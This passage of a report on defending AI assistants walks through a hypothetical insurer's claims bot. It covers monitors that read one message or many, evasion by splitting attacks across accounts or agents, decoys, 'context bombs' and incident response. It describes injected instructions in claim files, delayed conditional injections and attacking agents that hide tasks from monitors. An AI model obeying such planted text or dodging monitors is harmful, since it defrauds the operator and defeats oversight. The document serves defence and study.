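Permission does not reliably distinguish researchers from criminals. CodeWall relied on McKinsey's published disclosure policy, while Hacktron's first step was outside the rules of OpenAI's programme. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into. If he did, those companies may have recorded him as a helpful researcher.

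Databases also classify such cases differently. The AI Incident Database lists the McKinsey case as an incident (*Incident 1412*) because CodeWall reported real access to a live system. MITRE would probably call it an exercise because researchers carried it out. A combined count of incidents from both databases would therefore mix two definitions of "incident".

### Why the public record is thin

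A campaign enters the public record only if a victim or outsider notices it and someone publishes it. As an invented example, if criminals run 200 campaigns, victims notice 10% of them, and 10% of those become public, the record contains two. If researchers run 20 campaigns and publish 18, research makes up 18 of the 20 recorded cases. A reader will conclude that 90% of attacks are research, although criminals ran ten times as many campaigns as researchers did.

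The law requires companies to disclose some attacks. Meta's total is public because the stolen accounts held personal information and Maine publishes the notices it receives. The insurer might have no similar duty if a thief obtained 75 false payouts without touching anybody's personal data. It could treat the loss as ordinary fraud and tell only the police and its auditors. McKinsey issued its statement after CodeWall had published, and there is no way to know how many firms fixed a similar flaw after a researcher reported it and agreed not to publish.

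Those who do publish usually have something to sell. CodeWall ends its account by inviting companies to try its product, and Hacktron sells security testing. Neither has a reason to write about failed attacks, so the published cases cannot give a success rate. Their targets have an incentive to play down the attacks. Meta emphasised that its tool had worked, and McKinsey that client data was safe. The most reliable facts are those that both sides accept, such as the flaw in Lilli, or those that count against the party reporting them, such as the 44 days Meta took to notice the takeovers.

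Even an honest company can report only what its logs show. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the thieves had looked at, and it could not fully separate their resets from those of the real owners. AI systems are also harder to audit because the text that caused an action may exist only briefly, when the software assembles it for the model. If the insurer keeps its emails and payment records but not the passages that the retrieval step selected, an auditor who finds a wrongful payout of 480 euros will see an ordinary email and an approval. The instruction that caused the payout may be in an old claim file that nobody thinks to open, and the insurer will attribute the payment to a mistake by the AI.

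## Detecting a campaign while it is under way

A filter that checks one message at a time may stop an email that tells the insurer's assistant to ignore its instructions, but it will miss much of the preparation for that email. Suppose a thief asks on Monday which photographs a windscreen claim needs, on Thursday whether small claims need any, and a week later how soon the money arrives. Honest policyholders ask the same questions every day, so the filter cannot block these questions without turning away customers. They look suspicious only as a sequence, which the filter does not check.

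Attackers can also split a job across conversations so that no single one reveals it. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which a weaker model breaks a hacking task into subtasks and gives them to stronger agents, describing each as ordinary engineering work. The weaker model solved none of the hacking tasks alone, but 37% to 40% of them with this help. A monitor that read one transcript at a time caught the divided attacks only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Criminals had already used this approach, and the paper cites a campaign against thirty victims that Anthropic pieced together from separate sessions and disclosed in 2025.

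Giving a monitor more of the history to read may not be enough to detect a campaign. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that just saw more of the history missed it, and only one that kept track of suspicious signs as they built up caught it.

### What to record

To see a pattern, the insurer needs records of more than the emails and payments.

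| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each message and the assistant's reply | The order of the questions, and how they changed after a refusal |
| The passages that retrieval selected, and where they came from | An old claim file that contains an instruction |
| Every tool call, including the ones that failed | Searches for other customers' files, or repeated payments close to the ceiling |
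| The account, sender's address and payout details | Which conversations may come from the same person |
| The filter's decisions and scores | A run of near misses |
| The version of the system prompt in use | An unauthorised change to the assistant's rules |

The records need a common reference number, so that an investigator can follow one claim from the email through the retrieved passages to the payment. Companies also have to keep them long enough to cover a whole campaign. The Instagram takeovers went on for 44 days before Meta discovered them, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the first two weeks. An intruder who controls the assistant's account should not be able to edit the records.

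Such logs are sensitive because claims contain medical and financial details. The insurer therefore has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them, but deleting them too soon would make it harder to catch a thief who works slowly.

### Stateful detection in image classifiers

Stateful detection means judging a sequence of requests together. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed it for online image classifiers. An attacker who can see only the classifier's answers usually makes an adversarial example by trial and error, sending thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do.

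Their detector keeps a history of each user's queries. A small neural network E turns every image into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. For a new image x, the detector finds the user's 50 most similar earlier images, x₁ to x₅₀, and calculates the average distance to them:

d(x) = (1/50) × Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖₂

If d(x) falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger one.

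Two standard attacks tested against the detector always succeeded in the end, but one set off 288 alarms on average and the other 6,377. Both triggered about one alarm for every 51 queries, the detector's maximum rate, because it needs 50 earlier images for comparison. A service that closed the account at every alarm would force the attacker to open hundreds of accounts to produce a single successful image.

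Attackers who knew about the detector and disguised their queries did better. The most effective of these attacks succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms on average. Chen and colleagues estimated that avoiding every alarm with one account would cost an attacker about $1,500 per picture, compared with $20 without the detector. Attackers have since improved, according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023).

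No detector of this kind can catch an attack that someone prepares on a private copy. Chen and colleagues state this limitation and suggest combining their detector with a classifier that resists such attacks.

Detection is harder when the queries are in ordinary language, because honest users also repeat themselves. An anxious policyholder may ask about the same cracked windscreen six times in slightly different words, and a detector that relied on similarity alone would flag them.

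### AdvGuard

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which applies the idea to attempts to extract a system prompt. AdvGuard sits in front of the model and receives only the user's queries, their order and a session number, not the model's answers or the system prompt.

AdvGuard first uses a language classifier to score each query from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles an extraction attempt, and blocks any query that scores above 0.8. This stage catches blunt requests and works from the first message.

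AdvGuard then compares each remaining query with the earlier ones in the session and links it to the most similar, provided the similarity exceeds a threshold. Nayan and colleagues set that threshold using 10,000 ordinary queries. Queries that connect through these links form a group, and the group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links:

s = Σ wᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the similarity between linked queries i and j. A long series of rewordings produces a large group with a high score. An outlier test picks out groups whose scores are unusually high for that session.

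The score does not show how a group is arranged. Four links of 0.8 add up to 3.2 whether each query develops the one before it or all of them are variations on a single question. A second neural network therefore examines the pattern of links and classifies the group as extraction or as honest work, such as polishing a letter. If the result is extraction, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in the session. AdvGuard first runs this full check when a group reaches 30 queries and repeats it every ten queries.

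| Test | Hostile queries caught | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of attack, mixed with unrelated single questions | 91.14–100% | 0–3.40% |
| Attacks mixed with multi-turn chats | 100% | 1.34–3.42% |
| Four kinds of attack at once, mixed with multi-turn chats | 98.00–99.11% | 0.10–3.40% |

AdvGuard's advantage over filters that check one message at a time was largest against LeakAgent, an attacking model trained to extract private information. PromptGuard caught about 35% of LeakAgent's queries and LLM Guard about 72%, while AdvGuard caught at least 94%. AdvGuard's first stage alone caught only 69% of hostile queries in the chat tests. Nayan and colleagues also tested AdvGuard as a defence for four small open models against two adaptive attacks. The attacks recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. The checks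 added about 33 milliseconds per query.

These are good results, but the tests favour the detector. One query in ten was hostile, a far higher share than most services would see. Nayan and colleagues also sent the defended system every draft from the attacks developed on a private model, where a real attacker might send only the best.

The 30-query minimum is a bigger problem. JustAsk needed 4.8 turns on average to extract what it counted as a closed model's system prompt, and AdaptPrint needed six messages to identify a base model. Neither would normally reach the stage where AdvGuard examines the pattern, so the insurer would rely on the first stage, which judges one message at a time.

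AdvGuard also does not cover attackers who use several accounts or attacks that arrive through documents or tools. It would not detect an instruction in a garage's invoice, because the honest policyholder who forwards it is not asking suspicious questions.

### The base-rate problem

A detector can be accurate and still bury its owner in false alarms. Suppose a large service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Staff receive 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

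P(attack | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.005) ≈ 1.9%.

Checking every alarm at five minutes each would occupy 53 people for a full working day. Catching every hostile conversation instead of 95% would add only five true alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%.

Axelsson made this argument about ordinary computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, twenty of them caused by intruders. Even if a detector caught all twenty, its false-alarm rate would have to be one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected that a security officer who kept finding nothing would learn to ignore the alarms, even if there were few of them. At AdvGuard's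 worst false-alarm rate, 3.4%, a million honest queries would produce 34,000 false alarms.

Counting alarms by account helps enormously. Suppose every user of the service holds 20 conversations a day, which makes 50,000 accounts, and five of these belong to attackers who use them only for hostile conversations. Each attacker sets off about 19 alarms. An honest user sets off 0.1 on average. If false alarms are independent of one another, the chance that an honest account has five or more in a day is

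P(5 or more) = Σ C(20, j) × 0.005ʲ × 0.995²⁰⁻ʲ, for j from 5 to 20,

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j conversations out of 20. This comes to about 0.000000045. A rule that flags accounts with five alarms would therefore catch all five attackers and accuse an honest user about once every 14 months.

The rule also works with a much weaker detector. An attacker whose conversations trigger an alarm only half the time still has a 99% chance of triggering five in a day. But waiting for the fifth alarm delays detection, and by then a thief may already have collected several payouts.

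In practice, false alarms are not independent, because some honest people regularly write in ways that trigger a detector. A garage's standard invoice might say "approve immediately", or a company that trains staff to recognise fraud might keep sending examples of it. If half of the 5,000 false alarms come from 1% of the honest accounts, each conversation on those 500 accounts has a 25% chance of triggering one, and about 290 of the accounts will reach five alarms in a day. About 1.7% of the flagged accounts will then belong to attackers, slightly worse than the original 1.9%.

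Staff would see many of the same names in the alarms every day and could learn which ones to expect. But if the insurer stops checking a garage because its invoices always cause alarms, a dishonest employee there could exploit the system with less risk of being caught.

The five attackers can evade the rule by spreading their 100 conversations over 100 accounts, so that each account has only one hostile conversation. Lowering the limit to one alarm per account would bring back nearly all the false alarms.

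### Linking accounts

The service then has to find other evidence that conversations belong together, such as a shared topic. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built gives each conversation a suspicion score and places it in a cluster with similar conversations from all users. When enough moderately suspicious conversations collect in one cluster, a language model reads the highest-scoring ones together and assesses whether they form an attack. About 99% of requests never reach that slower step.

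| Honest conversations per hostile one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One transcript at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One transcript at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Reading across accounts helped in both settings and also caught campaigns earlier. Six people with full knowledge of how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variations of the same text under different accounts.

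Most of the refused conversations would still be honest, because hostile ones are so rare. The service in the example has almost 10,000 honest conversations for each hostile one, and refusing 1.47% of the honest ones would turn away nearly 15,000 a day. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage narrows as honest traffic grows and that a determined attacker can still avoid detection.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that some of this difficulty is permanent. Three accounts might each ask a harmless question, with answers that combine to make something dangerous. The accounts could belong to three strangers or to one attacker. If the requests are identical in both cases, everything the service can calculate from them is also identical, so it cannot tell which case it faces.

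Researchers tested ten policies on 91 tasks, along with 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of work. The limit on refusals was 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, every policy that stayed within both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt and all of them by the second. Retrying helps the attacker because each refusal or answer reveals something about what gets through, while the defender never learns whether a refusal stopped an attacker or a customer.

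The result depends on how many honest users ask for the same things as the attacker. When such requests were rare, one defence held the attack's success rate to about 40% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84% after five. The traffic was also artificial, so the study is better evidence of what a detector can infer than of how often such attacks succeed in real services.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs evidence from outside the requests, such as verified identities, payment records or a real cost for each new account. The insurer has more of this evidence than a free chatbot does, because every policyholder has passed some identity check and paid a premium, and a thief has to receive the money somewhere. Two seemingly unrelated customers whose payouts go to the same bank account deserve a closer look. A thief could avoid that overlap by using enough money mules, but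 would have to pay for them.

Model suppliers have used similar evidence against large-scale copying. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing helped expose the fake accounts used to copy Claude. According to *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), classifiers now ban tens of thousands of such accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign and with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The paper also examines when each request starts and when its answer ends, which a campaign cannot easily hide. Some honest customers also use software that spreads their requests over several access keys, which complicates detection here too.

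*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) finds that, without such links, a provider can spot a campaign only when its queries look more coordinated than those of any group of honest customers who happen to behave alike. After a hailstorm, thousands of the insurer's customers might send nearly identical claims on the same afternoon. A detector set to allow these claims would also let through a fairly large coordinated fraud. The paper's monitor caught some campaigns spread across many accounts, but the researchers found no setting that was usable when hostile accounts were as rare as they would be in a real service. They found it hardest to detect relays, in which a company passes its own customers' questions to someone else's model, as Anthropic says Moonshot did. Much of that traffic consists of genuine questions from real people.

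### Decoys

A decoy avoids much of the base-rate problem because honest users have no reason to touch it. The insurer could create a claim file for a policyholder who does not exist, or leave a fake password in a configuration folder. Security firms call these decoys canaries or honeytokens. An alarm that goes off once a month because somebody tried the password is worth investigating, even though the service handles millions of conversations.

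The insurer has to choose the place carefully. If the false file describes an ordinary cracked windscreen, the retrieval step will sometimes select it for a real claim. A password is less likely to cause such accidents, but a staff member or a security scan may still find it by chance.

Operators can also put a canary word, a random string, in the system prompt and check whether it appears in any reply. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested this feature in two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff, and found that neither tool's version detected prompt leaks effectively. They proposed improvements, but the method misses replies that reveal the substance of the instructions without repeating the string.

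Decoys work best against intruders who explore the system. If an injected prompt first makes the assistant list everything it can reach, the assistant may well open the false claim file. But a thief who already knows how the assistant works and asks only for a payment of 480 euros won't cause it to open that file.

### Context bombs

Some decoys also try to stop an attacking AI agent or waste its time. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, proposed misleading such agents with false information, exposing them with honeytokens and trapping them in loops. Tracebit, a security firm that sells decoys, calls its version context bombs. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes the method as prompt injection used for defence.

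The first version appeared in July 2026 as a short text inside a decoy secret. When an attacking agent read it, the text triggered the safety training of the agent's own model, and the agent refused to continue. Tracebit's *Context bombs* reports that, over 152 runs with five models, full takeovers of the cloud account fell from 36% of runs to 1%.

In October the company tested nine broader techniques on seven models, in 773 runs in a cloud environment it had built for the tests (Tracebit, *Making attacking agents pay*, 2026). Each agent started with a login with few privileges and had two hours to reach up to nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. Every run included ordinary decoys. Some of the nine techniques gave the agent pointless work, and others steered it away from real targets.

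| Measure | Ordinary decoys only | All nine techniques added |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives reached per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Runs that reached at least one | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Model cost per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

*‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reported a 91% cut in attack success, which comes from the first row. But an intruder may need to reach only one objective, and the share of runs that reached at least one fell by 81%, from 99% to 19%. The cost per objective rose 23-fold, mostly because agents reached about eleven times fewer objectives, while a typical run cost only about twice as much. A cost of $31 will not deter a thief who expects to steal thousands of euros.

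The nine techniques varied widely in effectiveness. Used alone, a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys cut successful runs on four of the models from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Encrypted files that were slow to crack raised GLM 5.3's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but the model still succeeded in all ten runs.

Results for OpenAI's Astra are less encouraging. It reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs with every technique in place, although it took nine times as long. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive and expects its methods to end up in training data. The tests included only about ten runs for each model and setting, and Tracebit has an obvious interest in the outcome. The extra hour may be the most dependable benefit, but only if somebody is watching the alarms.

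Context bombs would protect the insurer's network but not its inbox. They are also risky for a company that runs its own AI agents, because text written to mislead an intruder's agent may also mislead the claims assistant if the retrieval step finds it.

### Signs that an attack is targeted

Most hostile traffic is indiscriminate. The honeypots recorded tens of thousands of greetings from people looking for any open model. The insurer wants to know when someone is targeting its system in particular, because that person is more likely to return with a better attack. Several signs can help identify such a person, though each could have an innocent explanation.

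| Sign | Bulk probing | Targeted campaign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Would suit any assistant | Uses the insurer's own field names or limits | A garage that sends invoices every week |
| Reach | Other firms receive the same text | No other firm has seen it | Other firms have not looked |
| Reaction to failure | Repeats the text or moves on | Changes it to fit the assistant's last answer | A customer rewording a question |
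| Use of tools | Tries whatever is there | Goes straight to one tool or file | A customer who has claimed before |
| Other activity | None | Someone also probes a test server or calls the claims desk | Coincidence |

The table omits message volume because it can be misleading. A scanner may send 20,000 messages in a day, while a thief who has rehearsed on a private copy may send only one. Message counts would also have been misleading during the Instagram takeovers, because many of the requests probably came from people who had copied the method from Telegram and done no research of their own.

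The base rate matters here too. Suppose one hostile conversation in 1,000 belongs to a targeted campaign, and a sign appears in half of those but in only 1% of bulk probes. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds by 50, but the chance that the conversation belongs to a targeted campaign is still only about 5%. A second sign of the same strength raises it to about 71% if the two are independent, but they often won't be, since a person who knows the insurer's field names probably also knows which tool to ask for.

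The insurer can create a stronger sign by planting a false detail where only someone researching the company would find it. It might invent two claims tools, naming one in a technical document and the other in the system prompt. Anyone who emails the assistant about either tool has studied the company, and the insurer can tell from the name where they found it. The insurer can then search its logs for everything else that sender has asked. A lack of such emails doesn't rule out a campaign, because a careful thief may read about a tool and never mention it.

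## Containing the attack, repairing the system and informing others

Suppose the insurer searches its logs and finds nine payouts of 480 euros in two days, all for dented doors and all to bank accounts it had never paid before. Staff do not yet know whether an injected instruction caused the payouts, where that instruction is, or whether the thief has also read claim files. They have to limit the damage before they know these things, while preserving the evidence.

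### Stopping the payments

The first step is to suspend the payment tool. The assistant can still answer questions and collect documents while staff release the money. If it normally settles 400 small claims a day and each takes a person ten minutes, the insurer needs about eight people to do this work. Shutting down the whole assistant would also leave every other email unanswered.

Staff should turn the tool off in the payment software rather than add a line to the system prompt, which the model could fail to follow. The assistant can also email strangers, so a person should check its outgoing replies until the insurer knows whether the thief was after data.

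The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends different first measures for different systems. Operators disable an agent's tools, quarantine the data sources of a system that relies on retrieval, and reset the memory of a system with long-term memory.

CoSAI tells responders to copy the evidence before containing the attack, while a post on Microsoft's security blog tells them to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. Responders can mostly avoid this conflict by starting with a measure that deletes nothing. Turning off a payment tool destroys no evidence, for example, but resetting the AI system's memory may erase the only copy of the attacker's instruction. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre similarly advises keeping containment reversible.

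The insurer could also leave everything running and watch the thief. NIST's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), notes that some organisations redirect attackers to an isolated copy of the system for this purpose. It warns that delaying containment is dangerous, because the attacker may break into other systems, and advises consulting lawyers first. The insurer already has nine bank accounts to trace, so it probably has little to gain from waiting.

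### Keeping the evidence

In an ordinary incident, a responder repeats the attacker's input, sees the same fault, finds the faulty code and checks that a patch fixes it. But Microsoft points out that a model may respond differently to the same prompt on another day.

Suppose the planted instruction works one time in five. An investigator who replays a claim five times has a 33% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs with probability p, the investigator needs

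n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

replays. That is 14 if the fault occurs 20% of the time and 299 if it occurs 1% of the time. The formula assumes that the replays are independent and that nothing else has changed. If the supplier has updated the base model since the attack, the investigator is testing a different system.

The insurer therefore has to rely on its logs, and should save the model's settings and the state of the search index. CoSAI also recommends copying the model itself. The insurer can't do this because it rents the model, but it can ask the supplier to keep that version available. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that in June 2026 Microsoft published a guide to reconstructing events in Copilot and its Azure AI services. Even with a guide, investigators can't recover text that wasn't saved, and Microsoft acknowledges that AI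 systems often log little by default to protect privacy.

There may also be no faulty line of code. Microsoft describes the root cause as "a probability distribution shaped by training data, context windows, and user inputs". This description fits many prompt injections, but investigators should look for an ordinary flaw first. Meta's assistant sent reset links to thieves because of a bug in an identity check, and McKinsey's Lilli had an SQL injection flaw, both of which programmers could fix in the usual way.

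### Finding what the attacker left behind

The investigators can start by listing the passages the retrieval step selected for each of the nine payouts. If the same old claim file appears in all nine, they should read it. After copying and removing the file, they also have to remove its entry from the search index and check any summaries the assistant wrote after reading it.

Searching for the exact wording of the instruction will find copies but not reworded versions, so the insurer should also review everything else from the same sender and every other claim in which the file appeared. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who examine only the systems they know were attacked may underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere.

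If the assistant has long-term memory, CoSAI recommends blocking access to the suspect entries, saving a snapshot, and comparing the suspect entries with earlier harmless ones before deleting or relabelling anything. Staff should compare the system prompt and tool definitions with approved copies stored where the assistant's account cannot write.

Another CoSAI playbook covers injections, and the response depends on how the injected text got in. If a user typed it, staff suspend the session. If it was in a retrieved document, they filter or remove the document. If it was in the agent's own configuration, they take the agent offline, which makes sense because an altered configuration affects every conversation. Detection is the weak point, because the playbook relies on scanning for known hostile templates, and a thief who has practiced on a copy of the filter will have avoided those.

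The insurer then replaces every password, key and token that the assistant's account could read, including the login for the claims inbox. It should also end open sessions, since a new password does not always log out somebody who is already in. It is usually best to close the thief's way in first, because they could otherwise steal the new credentials too, but the insurer should immediately replace any key that somebody is misusing.

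### Restoring and retesting

Microsoft repairs its own AI systems in three stages. In the first hour, staff block known bad inputs and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases and widen the blocks. Changes to filters, models and the system around them take longer, which Microsoft accepts because the first two stages have given it time to make them.

Before turning payments back on, the insurer should replay the original attack and variations of it many times, since one failed attempt proves little. By the formula above, 299 failures in a row would rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but only for the texts the insurer tried. The insurer could then restore payments in stages, perhaps starting with claims under 100 euros and having a person check each one. Microsoft recommends a period of close monitoring after each stage.

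### What the current guidance covers

| Guidance | Most useful for | Main gap for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (Nelson and colleagues), April 2025 | Priorities, evidence and notification in any incident | No steps specific to AI |
| OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) | Dealing with suppliers | Much of the repair advice assumes that the victim owns the model |
| CoSAI, October 2025 | Containment by type of system, and ready-made playbooks | Detection by known templates |
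| CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) | What to share with the US government and industry | Not a plan for containing an attack |

NIST's latest guide leaves out detailed procedures because, Nelson and colleagues write, these now change too often and vary too much between organisations for a single fixed document. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, gives more detail, but its repair steps for attacks on AI systems include cleaning training data, retraining the model and checking the signatures on model files. None of those would remove an instruction from a claim file. Its chapters on suppliers are more relevant, and include advice to ask the supplier for a written statement of what it has fixed and what risk remains.

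The insurer can handle AI incidents without a separate emergency organisation. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, proposes extending existing incident response, and its examples of harm include losses from agents' automated transactions. The insurer's fraud investigators already know how to trace a payment, but they need to work with someone who can read the assistant's logs.

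All this guidance rests mainly on professional judgement. It gives the insurer a sensible order of work, but no measured estimate of how much sooner an attack will end if the insurer follows it.

### Blocking the observed wording

The fastest repair is to block the text the attacker used. A fixed list of forbidden phrases takes minutes to update but catches few rewordings. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defender who has seen a single attack can block others like it.

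Peng and colleagues used six kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each with a filter on its input. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each kind. Another language model then wrote 1,000 imitations with different harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. The defence learned from these imitations and from ordinary messages. They tested it on new jailbreaks of the same kind and on variants missing from its examples, such as a request in Morse code when the earlier examples had used a different cipher.

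The best of five methods was to retrain the filter. With one example of each kind of jailbreak, retraining cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar jailbreaks and 93.6% on the variants, and only slightly increased refusals of ordinary messages. Another method, which used a language model to write text-matching patterns, cut the success rate of familiar jailbreaks at least 15-fold after one example, but did much worse than the retrained filter on the variants. Generating more imitations helped far more than using a better model to write them.

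These results are impressive for so few examples, but a 93.6% cut still leaves a persistent attacker a good chance of succeeding. If an attack originally worked 40% of the time, it would now work about 2.6% of the time, and 100 independent tries would have a 93% chance of at least one success. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, so they did not test an attacker who studied the new filter and adapted to it. And they assumed that somebody would notice successful attacks afterwards, which is hard when the attack produces a plausible payout for a dented door.

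Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tests a fixed filter on 300 disguised requests, some encoded, some inside program code and some in a role-play template, and argues that filters should be updated continually. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed filter whose software monitors live traffic for two kinds of failure, new forms of jailbreak and harmful subjects that the filter does not cover. Once a failure is confirmed, three AI agents produce an updated filter.

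*GuardrailAgent* (2026) also collects new jailbreaks from the web. In its main tests, it detected 93.9% of attacks. In a separate test, where it learned from the attacks it missed, average detection reached 80% after 90 hostile prompts. At 80% detection, an attacker with five independent tries would have a 67% chance of getting at least one past it.

All this work concerns jailbreaks, in which an attacker asks for something the model should refuse. The insurer's problem is harder because its assistant is supposed to approve claims. A filter that learns from the thief's invoice may start to block invoices from honest garages that use similar wording. If the filter updates automatically, a dishonest garage might send hostile invoices in a competitor's style so that the filter blocks the competitor's real ones.

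Microsoft calls lists of blocked inputs necessary in an emergency but "a losing proposition as a permanent solution".

### Removing the ability to do harm

The other kind of repair limits what happens when some future text fools the model. The simplest version is to narrow the assistant's permissions. If the assistant needs only the sender's own file and five similar claims with the names removed, its account should not be able to open every file. If the payment software sends money only to bank accounts that the insurer has verified, the nine payouts fail whatever the model writes. This barely inconveniences honest customers, since most have already given the insurer their bank details.

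Human approval takes more work. If a person spends two minutes on each of the 400 daily claims, the checks take over 13 hours a day. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests may also start approving them without reading. They could miss an attack even when they do read the email, because Ayoub and De Ceukelaire showed that an email can display one text to a person and another to an agent. The insurer could reduce the work by requiring approval only for payouts to new accounts. It could also show reviewers the destination and amount directly from the payment software, so they don't have to rely on the assistant's summary.

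Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025), an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session: it reads untrusted text, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. The insurer's assistant has all three, so under the rule it needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta offers the rule as a minimum. Willison objected that two properties can be enough to do damage, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things might delete records without access to private data. Meta did not publish figures on how much useful work an agent loses under the rule, and the loss will depend on how the operator applies it.

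Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich describe a more extensively tested design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model reads the untrusted text and returns values such as an amount or a date, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the operator's rules before every tool call. An instruction in an invoice can corrupt a value that the second model extracts, but it cannot add a payment to the program.

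On AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that CAISI also used, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also needed nearly three times as much text from the models, which makes it slower and more expensive. If the insurer's completion rate fell by the same seven percentage points, people would have to handle 28 more claims a day, which would take just under five hours. This is only a rough estimate, because AgentDojo does not test insurance claims.

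CaMeL relies on a trusted user to make the request. The insurer's requests come from strangers, so the insurer would have to write the steps itself: find the policy, extract the amount, compare it with similar claims, then pay the verified account or pass the case to a person. This fixed plan would suit windscreen claims better than unusual ones. It would not stop a policyholder who forges an invoice for 480 euros, because that fraud does not depend on changing the plan.

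### When the attacker comes back

A thief who has lost one route may study the repair and return. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Repair | Time needed | Cost to honest customers | What a returning thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the exact wording | Minutes | Very little | Reword it |
| Retrain the filter on imitations | Hours | A few more refusals | Search for wording further from the examples |
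| Require human approval | A day | Slower payouts | Mislead or tire the reviewer |
| Pay only verified accounts | Days or weeks | Some delay for new accounts | Take over a customer's account |
| Keep untrusted text from choosing actions | Months | Fewer claims settled automatically | Lie about the amount or the damage |

Filters weaken the most when attackers study them, as the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed. Fixed rules hold up better. A thief who learns that the payment software accepts only verified accounts knows what to attack next, but still can't use a persuasive message to get money sent to an unverified account.

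Separation designs can also have gaps. According to Brodt and colleagues, attackers have got past agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text by planting a conditional instruction. The instruction does nothing during the current task, but it enters the conversation and takes effect when the user later writes something like "thanks". The separation therefore has to last for the whole conversation. If the insurer's second model returns a free-text summary and the first model reads it on the next turn, the attacker's text has reached the model that chooses the actions. Restricting the second model's output to numbers, dates and choices from a list would close that route.

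The insurer needs both kinds of repair, because a new filter can protect it this afternoon while a redesign takes months. But once the filter stops the visible attack, the redesign may never happen. Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding how long a containment measure should last, such as a few hours for an emergency workaround or two weeks for a temporary one. Giving the new filter an expiry date means somebody has to decide what replaces it.

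### Whom to tell

The insurer should first tell the model supplier and the filter's vendor, because they may be able to protect other customers. They need the exact text, the model version and a description of what the assistant did. The insurer should remove customers' personal details before sending this information, as CoSAI advises. It should also quickly tell the banks that received the money, while the money may still be recoverable.

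Sharing also makes more work for the attacker. If the first victim's report leads to a fix for the shared base model and filter, the thief has to redo the work that made each further insurer easy to attack. Nelson and colleagues argue more generally that spreading detection methods lowers attackers' return on investment.

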